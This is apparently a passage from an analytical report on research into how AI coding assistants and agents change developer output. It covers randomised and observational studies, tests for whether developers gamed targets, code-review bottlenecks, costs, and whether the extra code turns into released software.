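The people who write code can change as well. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that 76% of the agent's users in Sarkar's data were software engineers, and that the rest included designers. If a designer starts submitting small fixes, the company merges more pull requests even if none of its engineers becomes more productive. Those fixes may be valuable, but they don't show a rise in output per developer. LeadDev reports that Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, welcomed the findings but warned that no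 single measure yet captures AI's economic effect on software engineering.

### Two studies that found no change

*Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot* (Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues, 2025) analysed commits from September 2022 to September 2024 by 39 developers at NAV IT, the technology division of a large public-sector organisation in Norway. Copilot became available halfway through that period. The 25 developers who used it showed no statistically significant change in how often they committed or how much code they changed.

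This study also gives an unusually clear example of selection bias. The Copilot users committed more than twice as often as the 14 non-users, but the developers who wanted the tool were already more active in the year before it arrived. Without that earlier data, the gap could easily be mistaken for a large benefit from AI.

Copilot users went from adding 188 lines of code a week to 200, while non-users went from 80 to about 70. Both changes were small, and the difference between them was about 22 lines a week, or 12% of what users had added before. With so few people, that could easily be due to chance. The researchers counted only commits to public projects by people who had volunteered their usernames, and they treated September 2023 as the start for every user, although some may have begun using Copilot later.

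The users' impressions of their productivity had little connection with their commits. None of the 25 thought it had fallen, though many were committing less often than before. In interviews, developers said they struggled less and spent less time searching for syntax, which wouldn't show up in commits.

The other study, *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024), had a stronger design. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned engineers at a large software company to start using Copilot or to keep working without AI for three weeks. The engineers filled in a short diary each day, and the researchers compared their recorded activity with the six weeks before. They found no significant change in pull requests, lines of code or time spent coding. Pull requests rose by an estimated 0.1 (p = 0.9).

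Butler and colleagues suggest several reasons. Three weeks may be too short to learn a new tool. Many engineers barely coded during the trial because they were on call, on holiday or in planning meetings. Engineers with access to AI reported using it in only 56% of their diary entries. A quarter of the engineers assigned to Copilot never used AI, and a quarter of the control group used it. The researchers excluded people who hadn't followed the instructions or completed the surveys, which left only 35 engineers with Copilot and 29 without. The company's software was also very large and partly decades old, and METR's developers had trouble using AI on that kind of code.

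The engineers nevertheless came to like AI tools more, and their average rating rose from 2.72 to 3.61 out of 5. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain why they measured no gain.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Tool | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2022–2023 | Random access, 4,867 developers | 26% more pull requests |
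| Butler and colleagues | Copilot, 2023 | Random access, 64 engineers | No significant change in pull requests |
| Stray and colleagues | Copilot, 2023–2024 | Before and after, 25 users and 14 non-users | No significant change in commits |
| Heilman and colleagues | Copilot in code editors, 2025 | Heavy weeks and weeks of no use, 16,223 engineers | 40.5% more pull requests |
| Sarkar, as reported by LeadDev | Cursor's agent | 24 organisations and 8 others | 39% more pull requests |
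| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Command-line agents, 2026 | Adopters and a synthetic comparison group | 24% more pull requests |

Sample size explains most of the apparent conflict between the null results and the others. In Cui and colleagues' data from Microsoft, weekly pull requests had a standard deviation of about 1.5. Suppose the engineers in the diary trial varied as much from week to week. With 35 and 29 people, three weeks of trial and six weeks of earlier data, the margin of error would be roughly

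1.96 × 1.49 × √(1/105 + 1/87 + 1/210 + 1/174) = 0.52 pull requests a week

where the numbers under the root are weeks of data from each group. That is about 60% of Microsoft's weekly average, whereas a 26% gain would be only 0.22 pull requests. The calculation is crude, and the true margin may be smaller because some of the variation is between people, which a before-and-after comparison removes. But even half the margin would be enough to hide a 26% gain. Butler and colleagues do list a statistical power of 1.0 for pull requests, which would mean the trial was practically certain to detect an effect, but this is hard to reconcile with their own concern that the groups were too small. The null results are evidence against a doubling of output, not against a gain of a quarter.

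Newer tools probably raise output more. Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete increased coding activity by 40%, and that adding supervised and then background agents brought the total increase to 180%, according to MIT Sloan. The studies in the table don't show such a clear progression, partly because they start from different baselines. If autocomplete added 26% and command-line agents added another 24%, engineers would produce 1.26 × 1.24 = 1.56 times as many pull requests as without AI. Nobody has measured that total, and multiplying results from different groups of people is risky, but the calculation shows why a 24% gain in 2026 doesn't mean that AI tools stopped improving after 2022.

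The measured effect of Copilot depends on the outcome counted, even for the same developers. In the three company trials, Copilot users completed 26% more pull requests, made 14% more commits, and built their code (turned it into a program they could run) 38% more often. The extra builds may mean more finished work, or more trial and error with Copilot's suggestions. Stray and colleagues counted commits at NAV IT, so if Copilot had the same effect there, they were trying to detect an increase of about 14% among 25 users.

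Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that open-source studies have found anything from no effect to 40% more merged pull requests. These studies often have to infer AI use from traces in public code. Counting AI users who leave no trace as non-users makes the two groups look more alike, which usually shrinks the estimated effect.

Company records avoid much of that problem, but the evidence from them comes largely from Microsoft. Microsoft's data had the most weight in the three-company result and were the only data in the studies of Copilot use in 2025 and of command-line agents in 2026. Murphy-Hill worked on both of those Microsoft-only studies, and Butler worked on the diary trial and the 2026 study. Microsoft's engineers work on many kinds of software, but they share review rules, internal tools and an employer that wants them to use AI, so a smaller company with different habits could see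 a quite different change in output.

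## One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of a company outside Microsoft, uses the company's records to examine what happened. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, and none of the researchers works there.

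Conditions at the company were about as favourable as they could be. It was young, encouraged experiments with AI and did not limit spending on AI tools. It also had plenty of new code, where most of the gain occurred. The researchers therefore treat their results as closer to an upper limit than to what an average company should expect.

The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and include logs of who used Cursor and Claude Code. Most of the analysis uses the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. According to the logs, 451 of them used one of the tools at some point and 113 never did.

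By April 2026 the company had met its goal. Active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the average of 21.2 in the first four months of 2025. The company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes engineers who produced none, increased by a factor of 2.31.

### Why the doubling isn't the effect of AI

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes over the same period. The increase didn't come from fast developers replacing slow ones, because the 246 developers who were active in both periods went from 22.9 pull requests a month to 49.3, a slightly larger rise than the average. But those developers could have had other reasons to open more pull requests, such as a new product, a change in how the company reviewed code, or the target itself.

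Comparing AI users with non-users in the same month would remove the effect of any change that affected everybody, but it would introduce selection bias, because developers who adopted AI early were opening far more pull requests than their colleagues before they had it.

He and colleagues combined the two comparisons in a difference-in-differences design, using proportional growth in pull requests rather than the change in their number. Suppose one developer opened 20 pull requests a month before using AI and opens 36 now, while a colleague without AI has gone from 10 to 12. The first developer's output has grown by a factor of 1.8 and the colleague's by a factor of 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is to multiply output by 1.8 ÷ 1.2 = 1.5. Anything that raised everyone's output by the same proportion cancels out.

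The full model does this for all the developers at once:

log(pull requests) = developer + month + β × AI + error

As in the Microsoft model of Copilot use, the first two terms account for each developer's usual output and for whatever affected the whole company in that period. *AI* is 1 for a developer who uses AI and 0 for one who doesn't. He and colleagues estimated β at 0.201. Because the model uses logarithms, this means AI users opened *e*^0.201 = 1.22 times as many pull requests as they otherwise would have, or 22% more.

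A simpler version of the model, with a single before-and-after term for the target instead of a term for each month, gives a β of 0.354, or a 42% gain. Nearly half of that apparent gain disappears when people are compared with colleagues in the same month.

### The jump at adoption and the gain from use

The 22% is an average over all the months after adoption, including early ones when many developers used AI only a little. To estimate the gain in April 2026, He and colleagues added a second term to the model, based on how many lines of AI-written code each developer had accumulated by the end of the previous month.

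Starting to use AI now accounted for a jump of 0.11 log points, or about 12%. Accumulated use added another 0.27 log points at the level of use in April 2026. The total is 0.38 log points, and *e*^0.38 = 1.46. The paper's main estimate is therefore that a developer using AI opened about 1.46 times as many pull requests as the same developer would have opened without it.

The part attributed to accumulated use is only an association. Nobody assigned developers to use AI more or less, so the kind of work they had may explain both their use and their output, as with the heavy weeks at Microsoft. Some of the relationship is also mechanical, because anyone who opens more pull requests with AI gets more AI-written lines. Counting lines only up to the previous month keeps the same work from being counted as both AI use and output. But it doesn't eliminate the problem, because a developer who is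 busy in March is probably still busy in April.

The differences between heavy and light users are hard to interpret. The quarter of developers who used AI most opened about three times as many pull requests as before, while average users gained 5% to 26% and light users gained nothing. But the researchers grouped developers by how much they used AI after adopting it, so the top group may include many whose output rose for some other reason. Heavy users' output had also varied widely before they adopted AI, which makes it a poor baseline.

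The effect "grows with use," but most of the growth comes early, so developers don't seem to need many months of practice. The model uses the logarithm of accumulated lines with a slope of 0.025, so the first 1,000 lines add 0.025 × log(1,001) = 0.17 log points, well over half of the 0.27. After that, each doubling adds only about 1.7%. A thousand lines isn't much at a company where the average developer changed more than 5,000 a month even before the target.

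A separate analysis by time since adoption fits this reading. Developers' average gain was 32% after three months, 27% after six and 41% after nine, with no steady rise after the first month. He and colleagues recommend that companies plan over several quarters. That may still be sensible, because people adopt AI at different times and some take a while to use it for much of their work.

The estimated total gain also depends on the researchers' choice of a logarithm to measure accumulated use. Other reasonable formulas gave ratios from 1.40 to 1.59.

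### Methods that gave smaller effects

When people adopt at different times, the standard way of fitting these models can compare a developer who adopts in September partly with one who adopted in March. This distorts the comparison if AI is still raising the March adopter's output. He and colleagues therefore tried two other methods, one by Callaway and Sant'Anna and one by Borusyak and colleagues, that compare adopters only with people who haven't adopted yet.

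| Method | Log points | Extra pull requests | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own past, with one term for the target | 0.354 | 42% | Yes |
| Own past and colleagues in the same month | 0.201 | 22% | Yes |
| The same, including months with no pull requests | 0.24 | 27% | Yes |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 0.162 | 18% | No |
| Borusyak and colleagues | 0.132 | 14% | No (p < 0.10) |

These are all average effects after adoption, so the smaller ones should be compared with the 22% rather than the 46% for April 2026.

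The two stricter methods give smaller effects mainly because of early 2026, when almost everyone had adopted AI and the few who hadn't were also opening many more pull requests. The stricter methods attribute that shared rise to company-wide conditions rather than to AI. He and colleagues think this understates AI's effect, and they may be right, because the logs missed some AI use. Of the 113 apparent non-users, 36 had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. Counting those 36 as users raises the first estimate in the table from 42% to 51%. But non-users' output would also have risen if the company had simply been busier that spring. All five estimates are positive, so the size of the effect is more in doubt than its direction.

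If AI users gained a factor of 1.46, then users and non-users roughly shared a further rise of about 43% (2.09 ÷ 1.46 = 1.43). Some of this could also be due to AI, for example if automated reviewers got everyone's changes merged sooner. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 and 2.09. The lower figure seems too high to be a true minimum, because they treat the whole association between accumulated AI use and output as an effect of AI.

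Better models might explain part of the shared rise, but the data can't show whether they did. Anthropic released three new models during the study, and AI users didn't gain significantly more than non-users after any of them. By the last release, only 36 developers had even one month without recorded AI use, so there was hardly anyone left to compare with.

### Whether developers gamed the target

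A public target gives people a reason to raise the number without doing more of the work it is supposed to represent. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), a paper about audits of British universities.

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an AI assistant. Employees' totals clustered at the threshold, and 31% of queries were repeats or unrelated to work. When the company lowered the target to 100, the number of queries fell by 30%, and repeated or unrelated queries accounted for about 90% of the drop. The sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7%.

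Similarly, some Amazon employees climbed an internal leaderboard by giving agents unnecessary tasks, as Tilo (2026) reports in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*. Amazon shut the leaderboard down. In October 2026 it told its software engineers that measures such as token use and the number of code changes were "deeply flawed", but that it would keep using them with care because they had correlated well with results that matter. Goodhart's law is a reason to expect that correlation to weaken as engineers learn which numbers their managers watch.

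Merged pull requests are harder to fake than queries, because each one normally needs someone's approval. Developers could still split their work into smaller pieces, pick easier tasks or work longer hours, and He and colleagues looked for signs of all three.

They first looked at when the gains began. If developers had mainly been responding to pressure, everyone's numbers should have jumped soon after the target was announced in June 2025. The change at that point was only about 10%, and the larger gains began when individual developers started using AI. The timing doesn't rule out gaming by a developer who started using AI and splitting pull requests in the same month.

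Splitting tasks should also make pull requests smaller, but they got bigger. The median rose from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. However, AI may use more lines to do the same job, so half a task could be longer than the whole task used to be. The number of files in each pull request is therefore probably a better guide. Splitting would normally reduce it, but it barely changed.

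The extra work wasn't mostly routine upkeep either. He and colleagues sorted pull requests into types using their titles and similar clues, and estimated how much each type had grown at April 2026 levels of AI use. New features had grown 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. But a third of pull requests fitted no category, and AI writes more uniform titles than people do, so some of the growth in features and fixes may come from clearer labels. The rise in bug fixes could also reflect an increase in bugs.

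Longer hours explain only a small part of the rise. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month in April 2026, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Over the same period, their pull requests per active day rose from 1.4 to 2.5. He and colleagues estimate that the extra days account for at most about a fifth of the gain.

Large-scale gaming therefore seems unlikely, though none of these checks can tell us whether the extra pull requests were worth having.

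### What the extra output cost

The company opened 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025, because it had more active developers and each produced more. Only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, also found that agents put pressure on review across a sample of 718 firms.

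The company coped mostly by handing review over to AI. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also left written comments on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without commenting.

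The doubling in merged pull requests is harder to interpret because human review became less common over the same period. In early 2025, a colleague had at least looked at nearly every merged pull request, but by April 2026 nearly a third of pull requests had no human review.

Changes that people did review took longer to merge. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with written human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered only because fewer pull requests received written human comments.

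Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times over the same period, so the cost per pull request rose roughly twelvefold, to about $19. If AI multiplied output by 1.46, a developer who opened 44.3 pull requests would have opened about 30 without it, so each of the 14 extra pull requests cost about $61. This rough estimate leaves out other AI tools and the time people spent on reviews.

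A company that tracks only merged pull requests would see none of these drawbacks. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026), an article for the software research group DORA, recommends pairing measures of delivery with the cost per accepted change and the share of code that teams must rework.

### What a steady revert rate leaves unseen

A rise in *reverts*, pull requests that undo an earlier change, can be a sign that more bad changes are getting through. Despite much less human review, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, because reverts per developer increased more slowly than pull requests overall. The share didn't rise for individual developers after they adopted AI either.

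He and colleagues also checked whether developers soon had to repair their AI-written changes. Within a week of merging one, developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same project, but the likelihood of opening a new feature rose by about the same amount. They seem to have been busier in general rather than busy with repairs. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%. The researchers consider this a small change, though the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%.

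A revert happens only when somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the whole change. If a new version of the bill-splitting app rounds some tips the wrong way, customers may not notice for months. When they do, the team will probably write a small fix and keep the rest of the change, so the error never appears in the revert rate. The revert rate is also a poor measure of whether the next developer can understand the code.

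He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't suddenly drop. They had no records of outages, customers' bug reports or releases, so their study can't show whether customers got twice as many improvements, or any more than before.

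## From code written to software shipped

Two other studies from 2026 tracked developers' work beyond the pull request, one in public GitHub projects and the other at several hundred companies. In both, the amount of coding rose much more than the amount of finished software.

*Pass-through* is the share of a gain at one step of production that carries over to the next. Suppose the team behind the bill-splitting app writes 10 changes a week, and the one colleague who knows the payment code has time to review 12. With agents, the team writes 25, but the reviewer still gets through only 12, and the rest wait in a queue that faster agents would only lengthen. A 150% rise in changes written therefore becomes a 20% rise in changes merged, so the pass-through is 20 ÷ 150, or about 13%.

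Planning and testing can also slow the work. The team could move people from writing code to planning, testing and review, so that more of the gain would reach shipped software. But a developer who has never worked on the payment code can't review it well right away.

### From lines of code to releases on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues measured output at each step for more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They identified Copilot users mostly from Microsoft's own records and users of other tools from public traces, such as a CLAUDE.md file or a branch name beginning with "codex/". The autocomplete users started in 2022, before chatbots became common, and the agent users started in 2025.

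Each adopter's match, a developer from the same week one year earlier, came from a pool of about 5.5 million established accounts. The match also had to have opened a pull request on the equivalent date. With an idle match, any busy stretch that began with the new tool would have looked like an effect of it. For each pair, the researchers then calculated

effect = (adopter's weekly output ÷ adopter's earlier average) − (match's weekly output ÷ match's earlier average)

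The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because the first weeks are misleading. Commits rose by 259% in the first week with a supervised agent, probably because people were trying it out.

The placebo tests suggest how much of the measured gain could come from developers being busy for other reasons, despite the matching. Developers who bought a GitHub subscription with no AI features had a burst of commits that soon faded. Those who began using Docker, a tool for packaging software, were still making about 23% more commits months later. Docker may have caused some of that increase, but even if it caused none, 23% is far smaller than the 109% increase for supervised agents.

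| Step | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Background agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% more | 741% more | 658% more | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 51% more | 187% more | 52% more | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 36% more | 109% more | 34% more | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 11% more | 65% more | 72% more | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 14% more | 26% more | 14% more | 1.5 times |
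| Releases | 10% more | 20% more | Not measured | 1.3 times |

Developers with all three kinds of tool made 180% more commits, but their projects had only 30% more releases, about one sixth of the increase in commits. The effect generally shrinks between commits and releases, but background agents raised pull requests more than commits, which makes sense because they open pull requests themselves.

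The last column adds the separate gains, so for commits it is 100% + 36% + 109% + 34%, or about 2.8 times. The researchers did not follow any single group of developers from no AI to all three tools. If the developers who adopted agents in 2025 were already using autocomplete, the gains should multiply instead, giving 1.36 × 2.43 = 3.3 times as many commits. The estimate for releases would hardly change (1.10 × 1.20 = 1.32), so the gap between commits and releases would be even wider.

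These figures are also averages of each developer's percentage change, so small contributors count as much as large ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output grows by only 11%. AI users as a group therefore did not necessarily produce 2.8 times as many commits.

The release figure needs the most careful interpretation. For each week, Demirer and colleagues took the projects a developer had committed to in the previous twelve weeks and counted how many published at least one release. A project that moves from weekly to daily releases still counts once a week. If one of a project's ten contributors doubles their output, total work grows by perhaps a tenth, so the release count may barely change even if nothing delays the work. The measure also leaves out most developers, because they had no releases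 in the weeks before adoption, so it misses anyone whose first release happened because of AI.

All of this would make the true effect on releases larger than 30%. But the effect could also be overstated, because developers with supervised agents worked on 26% more projects each week. Someone who contributes to more projects will tend to have more projects with a release, even if none of them releases more often. This could explain most of the 20% rise in releases with supervised agents. The rise also varied a lot between tools. Releases rose by 29% for people who adopted Claude Code, while the estimates for Codex and Copilot's supervised agent were close to zero.

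### A formula for one step

To explain why gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each step combines the output of the step before it with human effort. If the earlier step's output grows and the effort stays the same, output at this step grows by

gain = [θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- *A* is the factor by which the earlier step's output has grown, so *A* = 2.8 means 2.8 times as much.
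- θ (theta) is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly this step depends on that input. A 1% rise in input raises output by about θ%.
- σ (sigma) is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily extra input can make up for missing effort. When σ is close to 0, the step needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine for each body. When it is above 1, plenty of code can largely compensate for a lack of review.
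- ρ (rho) is just σ rewritten to keep the formula short.

The study's estimate of σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With an illustrative θ of 0.5, a 2.8-fold rise in input gives

gain = [0.5 × 2.8^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 0.523^(−1/3) = 1.24

so output rises by only 24%. As *A* grows without limit, *A*^(−3) shrinks to zero and the gain approaches 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26. The 2.8-fold rise has already delivered nearly everything that more input can deliver, and the rest has to come from the human side.

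That ceiling is very sensitive to σ. With θ still at 0.5, unlimited input can at most double output if σ is 0.5, or multiply it by eight if σ is 0.75. If σ is 1 or above, there is no ceiling. The accuracy of any estimated ceiling therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers can estimate σ.

They estimated it from the autocomplete results because autocomplete helps only with writing code, so any gain at a later step must have passed through the steps in between. They started from the measured rise in lines of code and looked for the values of θ and σ that best reproduced the rest of the column, which were roughly 0.75 and 0.25. Applying the formula once per step with those values gives the predictions below. The predictions for supervised agents assume that these agents also speed up only the writing of code.

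| Step | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, formula | Supervised agents, measured | Supervised agents, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% | 58% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% | 20% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | 9% |

For autocomplete, the formula predicts 9.1% more releases from the measured rise in code and 9.5% more from an infinite supply of it, which implies that better code suggestions would have added almost no further releases. Supervised agents did better than predicted at every step, which suggests that they help with more than typing. For instance, they can coordinate edits across several files and summarise a change for the reviewer. In the model, a tool that helps at a later step raises final output more than an equally powerful tool at an earlier step,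 because fewer steps remain to reduce the gain.

The formula's ceiling depends on σ, and the estimate of σ comes mainly from the steep first drop, from 228% more lines of code to 51% more files. Lines are the least reliable count in the table because AI often uses more of them to do the same job. Demirer and colleagues reply that developers using autocomplete accept or reject each suggestion, but developers can accept wordy suggestions. If the calculation starts from files instead, σ = 1 with a θ of 0.65 fits the remaining steps about as well as their values do, and with σ = 1 there is no ceiling. The data are good evidence that gains shrink on the way to release, but much weaker evidence that they have a hard limit.

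The model also holds human effort fixed at every later step and assumes the same θ and σ for each. The researchers call it highly stylised and don't present the two values as facts about software. But a developer who saves an afternoon of coding can spend it reviewing, so the formula probably understates how much gets shipped once people have adjusted.

### More new apps but no more use

Release counts don't measure demand for the software, so Demirer and colleagues looked at app stores, where they could count both new apps and their users.

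They first checked that coding had risen enough to notice. By early 2026, Claude Code alone had signed or written more than 5% of all commits to public GitHub projects. Since early 2025, merged pull requests and new projects had both climbed well above their earlier trends. Pull requests had climbed more steeply, as we would expect if gains shrink at each step.

New releases in software stores have also risen, though unevenly. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 until early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google Play, monthly launches fell from over 120,000 in mid-2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not see a similar acceleration, possibly because its developers use AI less.

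To measure use, the researchers added up the ratings (for Apple) or downloads (for Google and Chrome) that each month's new apps received in their first three months. If the extra apps had found users, these totals should have grown with the number of launches. They stayed roughly flat on Apple's store and Google Play, and kept declining for Chrome. During 2025, the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

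This is strong evidence against a wave of AI-built hits, but people may still benefit by switching to new apps that suit them better, without using more apps overall. Demirer and colleagues argue that the rising share of ignored apps rules this out. However, that share can rise while the number of apps that attract users also rises. If launches doubled while the share of apps reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would still have risen by a third (2 × 14 ÷ 21 = 1.33), and some of those apps may serve a few people very well.

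The study also can't show whether the new apps failed to attract users because they were bad or because they were good but hard to find among 100,000 others. Three months is a short time to build an audience. The figures also cover only new apps, whereas most professional developers spend their time improving software that people already use. If AI helped the bill-splitting team fix the tip calculation a month sooner, millions of diners might benefit, but the count of new apps wouldn't change.

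### Issues and reviews inside companies

The best evidence on software that companies develop privately comes from Chen and Stratton. They used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The August 2026 version of their study covers 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. It combines code records, calendars, AI usage and issues tracked in programs such as Jira.

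Chen and Stratton used a difference-in-differences design to compare firms that adopted a tool early with those that adopted it later or not at all. Companies usually have to run a pilot and get legal and security approval before buying an AI tool, and the time this takes varies a lot. Chen and Stratton argue that this delay has little to do with how fast a firm's output was going to grow. That is plausible, although a company in a hurry to grow might also push for faster approval.

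Early assistants such as autocomplete had small effects. Lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. After firms adopted agents, lines rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These effects are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because they average over everyone at the firm, including people who never opened the tool.

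A resolved issue is closer to finished software than a pull request, because teams mark an issue as resolved once the work is running in the live product. Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in resolved issues after agents arrived, and their estimates ruled out a gain above 12%. They also found no significant rise in completed *epics*, which are whole features or projects made up of many issues. To check whether teams were resolving larger issues rather than more of them, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time didn't change.

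Much of the extra code seems to have got stuck in review. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

A November revision, with data up to August 2026 from a slightly different set of firms, changes the findings somewhat. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the revision.

| After firms adopt agents | August version | November version |
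|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data end | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | 30% more | 44% more |
| Pull requests | 23% more | 35.7% more |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise, at most 12% | 13.7% more, borderline significant |

The new estimate for resolved issues, 13.7%, is above the August version's upper limit of 12%. The extra five months may include better agents and teams that had learned to use them, or the change in firms may have moved the result. Either way, the earlier limit applied only to what had happened by March. Even so, the pass-through from pull requests to resolved issues is only about 38% (13.7 ÷ 35.7).

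According to the revision, the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%, and the wait for a reviewer to start rose by a similar amount. Firms moved people towards review, with an estimated 22.7% less work going into coding and 43.4% more into review. The number of pull requests also rose by 35.7%, so review work per pull request increased by only about 6% (1.434 ÷ 1.357 = 1.06). Most of the added delay is therefore probably time spent waiting for a busy reviewer or for the author to make corrections, rather than extra reading.

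Hiring may not shorten the wait for code review by much, because new employees don't yet know the code. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew it. Woodruff argues from this that review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of a system, and that a company can't simply buy that understanding.

If the same amount of finished work needed fewer hours, firms might have cut jobs instead of producing more. The August version detected no change in employment after agents arrived and ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total workforce. The estimate for engineers was much less precise and ruled out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a modest loss of engineering jobs could have gone undetected.

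### What reviewers want from an AI-written change

Company records can show that reviews take longer, but not what reviewers find difficult. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners with code review experience, from 31 countries, about pull requests written largely by AI.

Most of the respondents' objections had little to do with AI itself. They were willing to review a change if it was small enough to follow, its author had explained why the project needed it and checked it beyond running the automatic tests, and a person would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. A correct pull request could still fail to meet these conditions. For example, an agent's fix for the tip calculation might pass every test and have a polished description, but if its author can't explain why it changes the rounding rule, the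 reviewer has to work that out.

Rahman and colleagues call this missing explanation, checking and ownership *reviewability debt*. The idea helps explain how a developer can truthfully report saving hours while the team gains little. When the author skips the work of understanding a change, the reviewer has to do it, usually while knowing less about what the author wanted.

The survey collected opinions and reactions to imagined scenarios, so it can't measure how many hours of work shift from authors to reviewers. Rahman and colleagues also describe research that measures parts of this burden. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This difference per change is fairly small, which suggests that the number of changes is a bigger problem than the trouble each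 one causes. Duma and colleagues found that many AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review.

Some open-source projects have begun to limit the demands on their reviewers' time. Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects they examined. Of those policies, 78% allowed contributions made with AI, but 74% required a human to be involved and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

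### Other reasons for the gap

Review is a convincing bottleneck in the company data because finished changes piled up waiting for it. If teams had run out of useful things to build, we would expect them to have written fewer changes. The GitHub results are less clear. Many public projects are one person's hobby, with no reviewer to wait for, and the extra code may have gone into experiments that nobody meant to release. METR's "Cadillac tasks" would also produce more code without more releases, since ten quickly built dashboards add many lines and commits but no software for customers to install.

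Counting releases and issues can also hide improvements. If the bill-splitting team publishes a new version every second Thursday, AI could double the number of fixes in each one without changing the number of releases. The prediction model Chen and Stratton used partly addresses the equivalent problem for issues by estimating how long each would take, but two issues that take the same time can differ greatly in value to users.

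Demirer and colleagues could see only public projects. When they checked their method against GitHub's internal data for November 2025, they found that it had identified just 24.2% of the people using background agents. Those people did 72.9% of their agent work where the researchers could see it, but the other three quarters of users may work quite differently. The Jellyfish data fill much of this gap, but Woodruff points out that they have their own bias, because companies that pay to analyse their engineering are probably more disciplined than most.

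A more hopeful possibility is that companies haven't finished adapting. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 to study AI in American factories, and found that productivity and profitability fell at first and improved later. Older businesses had the largest losses. The pattern may not carry over to software, because installing robots and rearranging production lines is slower and more expensive than changing who reviews code. But it is a reason not to conclude too much from a tool's first year.

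Among developers who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The GitHub data end in March 2026 and the app store data in May, so neither covers the models that developers are using at the end of the year. Better models could worsen the bottleneck by producing more code, or ease it by producing code that needs less checking. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers expect AI to help with the bottlenecks as it improves.

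Automated review is the most direct way to do that. In the formula, faster review multiplies the human effort by some factor *B*, and the last term becomes (1 − θ)*B*^ρ. With σ at 0.25, θ at 0.5 and 2.8 times the input, output was 1.24 times its old level. Doubling the input again, to 5.6 times, raises that only to 1.26. But if AI lets each reviewer handle 1.5 times as much, output rises to

[0.5 × 2.8^(−3) + 0.5 × 1.5^(−3)]^(−1/3) = 1.80 times

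A modest improvement in review is therefore worth far more than another doubling of code, at least if σ is really that low.

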